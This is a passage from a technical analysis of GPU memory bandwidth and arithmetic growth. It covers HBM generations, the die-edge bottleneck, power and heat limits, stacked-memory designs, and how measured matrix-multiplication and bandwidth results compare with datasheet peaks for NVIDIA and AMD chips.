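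The pooled rate is that high because HBM bandwidth both started higher and grew faster than GDDR bandwidth. In 2016, the P100 had 732 GB/s, while the fastest GPU in NVIDIA's previous generation, the M10, had 333 GB/s. Bandwidth grew by 18% a year from the C870 in 2007 to the M10 in 2016, but by 28% a year if the P100 is used as the endpoint instead. A single trend line fitted to all the GPUs treats the jump from GDDR to HBM as part of steady growth, which raises the estimated rate.

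The size of the jump is uncertain because some older cards split their bandwidth among several processors. The M10 has four, and the K80, from 2014, had two with a combined 480 GB/s. Measured against the K80's total, the P100's improvement in bandwidth was 1.5-fold rather than 2.2-fold.

The switch to HBM lowered machine balance, and tensor cores raised it only a year later. With the gains from 16-bit arithmetic and tensor cores removed, balance in the MIT series grew 12% a year. Removing the jump to HBM as another one-time gain raises this to between 15% and 17%. Excluding one-time gains only from arithmetic therefore understates the underlying gap between arithmetic and bandwidth growth.

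### Why the edge of the chip is a bottleneck

Arithmetic units fill the area of a processor die, but connections to HBM run along its edge, which engineers call the shoreline. Doubling a die's length and width makes room for four times as many arithmetic units but only twice as many connections.

Dies can't grow much larger, because the machines that print them expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *Upright DRAM on Logic*). No edge of a single die can therefore be longer than 33 mm. Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic into the same area, but they don't lengthen its edge, so bandwidth growth has to come mainly from faster connections.

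*MemExplorer* (2026) notes that designers typically use two of a chip's four edges for memory and reserve the others for links to other chips. The circuits that drive the memory connections also take up tens of square millimetres, according to *DeepStack* (2026), leaving less room for arithmetic.

Joining several dies increases their total area faster than the length of the outer edge, where HBM stacks connect. Two dies of 26 by 33 mm joined along their long sides have twice the area of one die, but their outer edge is only 1.4 times as long (170 mm instead of 118 mm). A two-by-two block has four times the area and twice the outer edge. A larger package doesn't make room for more stacks, because HBM connections have to be short and each stack needs its own stretch of the processor's edge.

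Taller HBM stacks mainly add capacity rather than bandwidth. Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2026) write in *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* that an HBM4 stack of only four DRAM dies already has the full bandwidth. Most of them work for SK hynix, which makes HBM.

### Power, heat and yield

With a fixed number of pins, the only way to get more bandwidth is to run each pin faster, which takes more power and makes clean signals harder to maintain. GDDR relies on fast pins, while HBM avoids much of this problem by using many slower wires. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking Down The AI Memory Wall* compares GDDR6 and HBM2 memory systems that each provide 256 GB/s. The GDDR6 connection uses 3.5 to 4.5 times as much power on the processor and 1.5 to 1.75 times as much area as the HBM2 connection.

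HBM now uses considerable power. Ma and Patterson give a rough figure of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 GB/s, or 41 GB/s per watt, compared with about 4 for a DDR5 module. At that efficiency, Rubin's memory would need about 470 watts to run at full bandwidth. For comparison, Del Sozzo and colleagues list a power rating of 1,100 watts for the entire B300.

Heat can also reduce bandwidth directly. A DRAM chip has to refresh its data regularly to avoid losing it, and the part being refreshed can't serve requests. In the memory that Long and colleagues model, refreshing takes 9% of the time below 85 °C and twice as much above it. A taller stack is harder to cool because the heat has to cross more layers.

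NVIDIA ran into these limits with HBM4. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA's request for more than 11 Gbit/s per pin forced all three memory makers to rework their designs, and that such speeds put more stress on the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each stack. The pins in the finished Rubin run at 9.4 Gbit/s.

Stacking makes defects more expensive because one bad die or connection can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 97% chance of being good, for example, 69% of twelve-layer stacks will work, but only 61% of sixteen-layer stacks. Manufacturers keep most real yields secret. Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%*, reports that Samsung reached "reliability yields" above 70% in internal tests of HBM4E, the next version of HBM.

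There is an economic limit as well, since Ma and Patterson find that HBM's price per unit of bandwidth has been rising.

### What HBM4E and custom base dies could add

HBM4E keeps the 2,048 pins of HBM4 but runs them faster. SK hynix has shipped samples that reach 16 Gbit/s per pin and are over 20% more power-efficient than the previous generation, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026). At that speed, a stack delivers 4.1 TB/s, in line with the 4 TB/s reported in Mujtaba's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026). Samsung plans to present a version that reaches 17 Gbit/s per pin, or 4.35 TB/s per stack, at a conference in February 2027. 박 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성전자 HBM4E, 핀당 17Gbps 구현…6개월 만에 최고속도 경신*, writes that NVIDIA has reportedly asked for 17 to 18 Gbit/s per pin.

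These speeds come from the fastest samples and are about double HBM4's listed 2 TB/s, but the gain over the fastest HBM4 is smaller. Samsung describes its 16 Gbit/s version as just over 20% faster than its HBM4, which implies a top speed of about 13 Gbit/s for its HBM4. Rubin uses roughly 70% of that top speed.

How much HBM4E adds to a real GPU therefore depends on how close to the maximum it runs:

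| Eight stacks of HBM4E | Gbit/s per pin | Bandwidth, TB/s | Compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 70% of 16 Gbit/s | 11.2 | 22.9 | 1.2× |
| At the full 16 Gbit/s | 16 | 32.8 | 1.7× |

The first row would be about one year's growth at the long-run rate for a stack, and the second about two and a half years'. The second row would also need around 670 watts for the memory if HBM4E is 20% more efficient than the HBM4 stack in Ma and Patterson's comparison. NVIDIA has already had to lower one HBM4 target, so a result between the two rows seems more likely than the full 16 Gbit/s.

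Custom base dies could increase bandwidth further. NVIDIA announced its own, called NVHBM, in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reports that it offers up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E and shrinks the memory circuits on the processor. NVIDIA is offering it to companies that design custom chips to work with its NVLink connections. A 30% gain equals about 15 months of growth at 24% a year, but such a gain comes only once per redesign.

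Another doubling of the pins would matter more. Samsung has said HBM5 will have twice the performance of HBM4E, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* suggests this could mean 4,096 pins per stack. HBM's first doubling came after 13 years, so a second one so soon would change the trend. But HBM5 is still a plan, and fitting twice as many connections into the same length of edge would also challenge processor designers.

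### Stacking memory on the processor

Placing DRAM on top of the processor would let connections cover the processor's whole area, so bandwidth would no longer be limited by its edge and could grow with area, as arithmetic throughput does. Of the options here, only this one could clearly change the long-run growth rate, but the designs with the highest bandwidth exist only as models.

Heat is the main obstacle to stacking HBM on the processor, because the processor's heat has to pass through every DRAM die. Long and colleagues model this arrangement and an alternative in which the DRAM dies stand upright, like books on a shelf, with coolant flowing between them. All of their designs use a single processor die.

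| Arrangement | Current technology, TB/s | Projected technology, TB/s | Limit with projected technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM beside the processor | 8.9 | 14.9 | Speed of the DRAM itself |
| HBM on the processor | No workable design | 3.1 | Temperature |
| Upright DRAM on the processor | 2.6 | 45.2 | Voltage drop |

The estimate for HBM beside the processor with current technology is realistic, since Rubin has 9.6 TB/s per die. With projected technology, upright DRAM would have three times the bandwidth of HBM beside the processor, which is about how much the bandwidth of an HBM stack grows in five years. With the connections demonstrated so far, it would have less than a third of that HBM's bandwidth. The higher figure depends on much finer connections, and the thin bottom edge of each DRAM die would still have to carry both data and power. The connections could carry 64 TB/s, but the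 supply voltage would drop too far before the memory reached that speed.

Yoon and colleagues remove the central processor. Their design has 16 HBM4 stacks, each with small arithmetic units in its base die, for a total of 44 TB/s. Each unit reads only its own stack, so adding stacks doesn't require a longer processor edge. Each stack provides 2.75 TB/s, only about 15% more than in Rubin, so nearly all of the bandwidth advantage comes from having twice as many stacks.

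Yoon and colleagues' design is only for generating text, so they limit the arithmetic units to save area, power and money. Ma and Patterson also suggest running stacked processors at lower clock speeds to keep them cool. The first 3D-stacked accelerators would therefore probably have a low machine balance, because they would have less arithmetic throughput as well as more bandwidth. Adding them to a trend for general-purpose GPUs would overstate how much memory technology had improved.

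## Peak specifications compared with measured speeds

All of the growth estimates so far use datasheet peaks. Epoch AI defends peak performance as a useful upper bound and a standard basis for comparing chips. Peaks give accurate growth rates for measured speeds if every generation reaches about the same share of its peak. That share has fallen somewhat, from 87% on the A100 to 80% on the H100 and 78% on the B200 in the best BF16 matrix multiplications.

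Measured memory bandwidth probably stays at a steadier share of its peak than measured FLOP/s does. For NVIDIA's GPUs, the measured gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth has therefore grown slightly more slowly than the gap between their datasheet peaks. For AMD's chips, the measured gap has grown faster than the datasheet gap. The choice of software can affect measured speeds more than either of these differences.

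### Why chips fall short of peak FLOP/s

Peak FLOP/s is calculated from a clock speed that a chip often can't sustain under heavy load. Arithmetic units draw more power the busier they are, and a GPU lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit.

In their paper on TPU v4, Jouppi and colleagues measured an average clock of 1,280 MHz when the A100 trained BERT. This was below the 1,410 MHz behind the chip's datasheet peak because NVIDIA's software capped the power. At the measured clock, the 16-bit peak is 283 TFLOP/s instead of 312. According to *peak FLOPS*, NVIDIA itself calculated the A100's peak for a supercomputer benchmark from 1,305 MHz, the clock that the chip can sustain at its power limit.

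Jouppi and colleagues warn against treating peak FLOP/s as a proxy for performance. The A100's peak is 1.13 times TPU v4's, yet TPU v4 was 1.15 to 1.67 times as fast in training runs with similar numbers of chips. The lower clock removes most of the A100's advantage in peak FLOP/s, but it can't explain why the A100 was slower.

*System Speed-of-Light*, a page of documentation for AMD's profiling software, likewise warns that some theoretical maximums assume the highest achievable clock and may not be realistic for all workloads.

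Power limits affect memory bandwidth much less than arithmetic speed. For *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran two tests on 16 H100s and 16 H200s, with power limits from 200 to 700 watts. One test multiplied 64-bit matrices of 32,768 × 32,768, and the other streamed 80 GB of data through simple arithmetic. The matrix test always used all the power it was allowed, and the chips lowered the clock of their arithmetic units to stay within the limit. The memory clock never changed. The H100 used about 350 watts to reach its best bandwidth, and it kept that bandwidth even with a 200-watt limit. The H200 used at least 550 watts and lost bandwidth at limits of 300 watts or less.

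Faster memory can also slow down arithmetic by drawing power that the arithmetic units could otherwise use. The H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100, but its memory draws more power, so it was slightly slower in the matrix test at the same power limit.

The power problem has probably grown with each generation. From the A100 to the B200, peak 16-bit speed rose 7.2-fold, but the power limit rose only 2.5-fold, from 400 to 1,000 watts. The B200 has to slow down unless it can do each operation with about a third of the energy the A100 uses.

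An accelerator's power limit can affect its measured speed. AMD's MI300X and MI325X have the same peak FLOP/s, but the MI325X, which has a power limit of 1,000 watts instead of 750, multiplied BF16 matrices 17% faster.

### The best matrix-multiplication speeds

The table below shows results from the Maximum Achievable Matmul FLOPS Finder, an open-source program that tries many matrix sizes and reports the fastest. A size of M × N × K means an M × K matrix multiplied by a K × N matrix. PyTorch is a machine learning library. CUDA and ROCm are NVIDIA's and AMD's software for running programs on their GPUs.

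| Chip | Format | Fastest size | PyTorch and CUDA or ROCm versions | TFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | BF16 | 1,024 × 10,240 × 5,120 | 2.6.0, CUDA 12.6 | 271 | 87% |
| H100 | BF16 | 2,048 × 2,048 × 13,312 | 2.7.0, CUDA 12.6 | 795 | 80% |
| B200 | BF16 | 1,792 × 16,128 × 3,072 | 2.7.1, CUDA 12.8 | 1,745 | 78% |
| B300 | BF16 | 12,288 × 18,432 × 1,024 | 2.9.1, CUDA 13.0 | 1,769 | 79% |
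| H100 | FP8 | 1,024 × 9,216 × 14,336 | 2.7.0, CUDA 12.6 | 1,403 | 71% |
| B200 | FP8 | 15,360 × 4,096 × 3,072 | 2.7.1, CUDA 12.8 | 3,433 | 76% |
| MI300X | BF16 | 10,240 × 15,360 × 8,192 | 2.5.1, ROCm 6.3 | 668 | 51% |
| MI325X | BF16 | 13,312 × 10,240 × 8,192 | 2.6.0, ROCm 6.2 | 785 | 60% |
| MI355X | BF16 | 12,288 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 2.8.0, ROCm 7.0 | 1,565 | 62% |

If the A100 ran this test at about the clock speeds described above, its lower clock speed would account for 7 to 9 percentage points of its 13-point shortfall.

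NVIDIA's H100 and B200 reach similar shares of their peak BF16 FLOP/s. The difference is smaller than the variation between individual GPUs in one server, which can be 5% or more, so it is weak evidence of a decline. The drop from the A100 to the H100 is more convincing. In FP8, by contrast, the B200 reaches a higher share of its peak than the H100 does.

The tests are also short: the program averages 100 repetitions, which take well under a tenth of a second on NVIDIA's chips at the BF16 sizes in the table, while the runs by Ujeniya and colleagues lasted at least ten minutes. The values in the matrices also affect power draw, because random numbers make transistors switch more often than constants do. Ujeniya and colleagues found differences of up to 100 watts from this alone, so a benchmark that fills its matrices with constants may run at a higher clock speed.

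Other tests of the B200 give very different results. In *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) put its sustained tensor-core speed at only 1,100 to 1,400 TFLOP/s, or 49% to 62% of the 16-bit peak. But they also report multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in 4.10 milliseconds. That takes 8.8 trillion operations, so the speed was about 2,145 TFLOP/s, or 95% of the 16-bit peak. They don't give the number format for this example, but if it was FP8, the speed would be 48% of the FP8 peak, which is much closer to their 49% to 62% range.

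In an earlier paper, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), the same researchers, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, tested individual tensor-core instructions and found that the B200 reached an even higher share of its peak, about 96% in most formats. However, they calculated the FP16 peak themselves, at about 2,000 TFLOP/s. Their FP16 result of 1,930 TFLOP/s is 96% of that figure, but 86% of NVIDIA's stated peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s.

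The comparison with the H200 can't be used to calculate growth rates because it lists 1,513 TFLOP/s for the H200 in BF16, which is 53% above the chip's dense peak. That figure matches the sparse BF16 peak of the PCIe version of the H100.

### Achieved memory bandwidth

To measure memory bandwidth, a program reads or copies far more data than the on-chip memories can hold, because with less data the test would partly measure the speed of those memories. On AMD's MI300A, for example, the largest cache supplies 17.2 TB/s, while the HBM supplies at most 5.3 TB/s.

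Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's 2026 paper gives the B200's sustained bandwidth as 6.8 to 7.1 TB/s, or 85% to 89% of the 8 TB/s on the datasheet. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. In the memory that Long and colleagues model, refresh time alone would limit bandwidth to about 91% of the peak.

Reports of bandwidth tests also need to specify the exact chip. The H100s that Ujeniya and colleagues tested have 94 GB of older HBM2e memory with a peak bandwidth of 2.41 TB/s, 28% below the standard version's 3.35 TB/s. Their ratio of peak 16-bit FLOP/s to memory bandwidth is about 410 FLOP per byte, compared with 295 for the standard version. Comparing a measurement from one of these cards with the standard datasheet would make the H100's memory look much less efficient than it is.

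### Measured machine balance

Measured machine balance is the best achieved FLOP/s divided by the best achieved bandwidth. The matrix tests above don't measure bandwidth, so the table below uses 87% of peak bandwidth, which is the middle of the B200's range, for all four GPUs.

| GPU | Measured BF16 TFLOP/s | Bandwidth at 87% of peak, TB/s | Estimated measured balance | Datasheet balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
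| A100 80 GB | 271 | 1.77 | 153 | 153 |
| H100 | 795 | 2.91 | 273 | 295 |
| B200 | 1,745 | 6.95 | 251 | 281 |
| B300 | 1,769 | 6.95 | 255 | 281 |

From the A100 in 2020 to the B200 in 2025, measured BF16 speed grew 2.1-fold every two years (45% a year), compared with 2.2-fold (48%) on the datasheets. Balance, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, still rose, but about a fifth more slowly than on the datasheets: 1.22-fold every two years (10% a year) instead of 1.28-fold (13%).

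The assumed A100 bandwidth affects the estimated growth rate, but measured balance probably still grew more slowly than datasheet balance. If the A100 reached only 80% of its peak bandwidth, measured balance would have grown by about 9% a year, and if it reached 95%, by about 12%. The A100 would have to reach 97% for the two to grow equally fast, which seems unlikely given the time DRAM spends refreshing.

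In the most recent step, from the H100 to the B200, FP8 balance fell by 5% on the datasheets but rose by about 2% with measured speeds and the same bandwidth assumption. Both changes are small enough to call FP8 balance flat.

On AMD's chips, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth (the balance) grew faster in measurements than on datasheets. From the MI300X in 2023 to the MI355X in 2025, peak BF16 speed rose 1.9-fold, but measured speed rose 2.3-fold. If both chips reach the same share of their peak bandwidth, balance rose 1.55-fold in two years (25% a year), compared with 1.28-fold (13% a year) on the datasheets. The MI325X's datasheet balance is 12% lower than the MI300X's, but its measured balance is about 4% higher, because the extra power raised its arithmetic speed more than the new memory raised its bandwidth.

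Based on the figures in Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's 2026 paper alone, the B200's measured balance could be anywhere from 155 to 315 FLOP per byte, depending on the test, if the fast matrix multiplication used 16-bit numbers. That twofold range is wider than the increase in balance from the 80 GB A100 to the B200. Measuring a trend in balance would therefore require running the same test on every chip.

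### How much depends on software

A matrix multiplication can run at very different speeds on the same chip, depending on how well programmers have adapted it to the hardware. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) compares two programs for 64-bit matrix multiplication on an H100. The program using cuBLAS, NVIDIA's ready-made library, reaches 84.6% of the chip's limit, while the one using CUTLASS, NVIDIA's toolkit for writing such programs, reaches 46.8%, even though both move the same amount of data to and from DRAM.

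New chips are at a disadvantage because programmers have had less time to tune software for them. The A100 result in the table uses software released more than four years after the chip, while the B200 result uses software released about a year after its announcement. AMD's MI300X reached 450 TFLOP/s with ROCm 6.1 and 668 in the table's later result, almost 50% more on the same hardware. In December 2024, after five months of testing, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen concluded in *mi300x vs h100 vs h200 benchmark part 1 training* that the MI300X's specifications did not represent its real performance. Comparing an early MI300X measurement with an MI355X measurement on better software would therefore exaggerate the growth in hardware speed.

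AMD now publishes its own measurements of what it calls max-achievable FLOPs. *Posts by Ben Sander* describes how AMD chooses matrix sizes and test conditions and reports the median clock alongside the speed. Recording the clock helps separate power limits from inefficient software, which a single percentage of peak can't do.

Software can make identical chips perform differently. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) tested two servers with the same B300 GPUs and found a 2.1-fold difference in how long a language model took to begin its answer. They traced the difference to one server's use of a development version of the software that ran the model. Because they tested a whole workload, the result is weak evidence about peak arithmetic speed, but it shows that a software problem could be mistaken for a hardware trend.

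Better software could in principle remove the whole difference between measured and datasheet growth for NVIDIA's GPUs. To match the A100's share of its peak, the B200 would need to reach 1,956 TFLOP/s, 12% more than in the table. The MI300X gained four times as much from software updates. But the B300, with the same BF16 peak, newer software and a 10% higher power limit, was only 1.4% faster than the B200. This suggests power limits, rather than immature software, account for much of the remaining shortfall.
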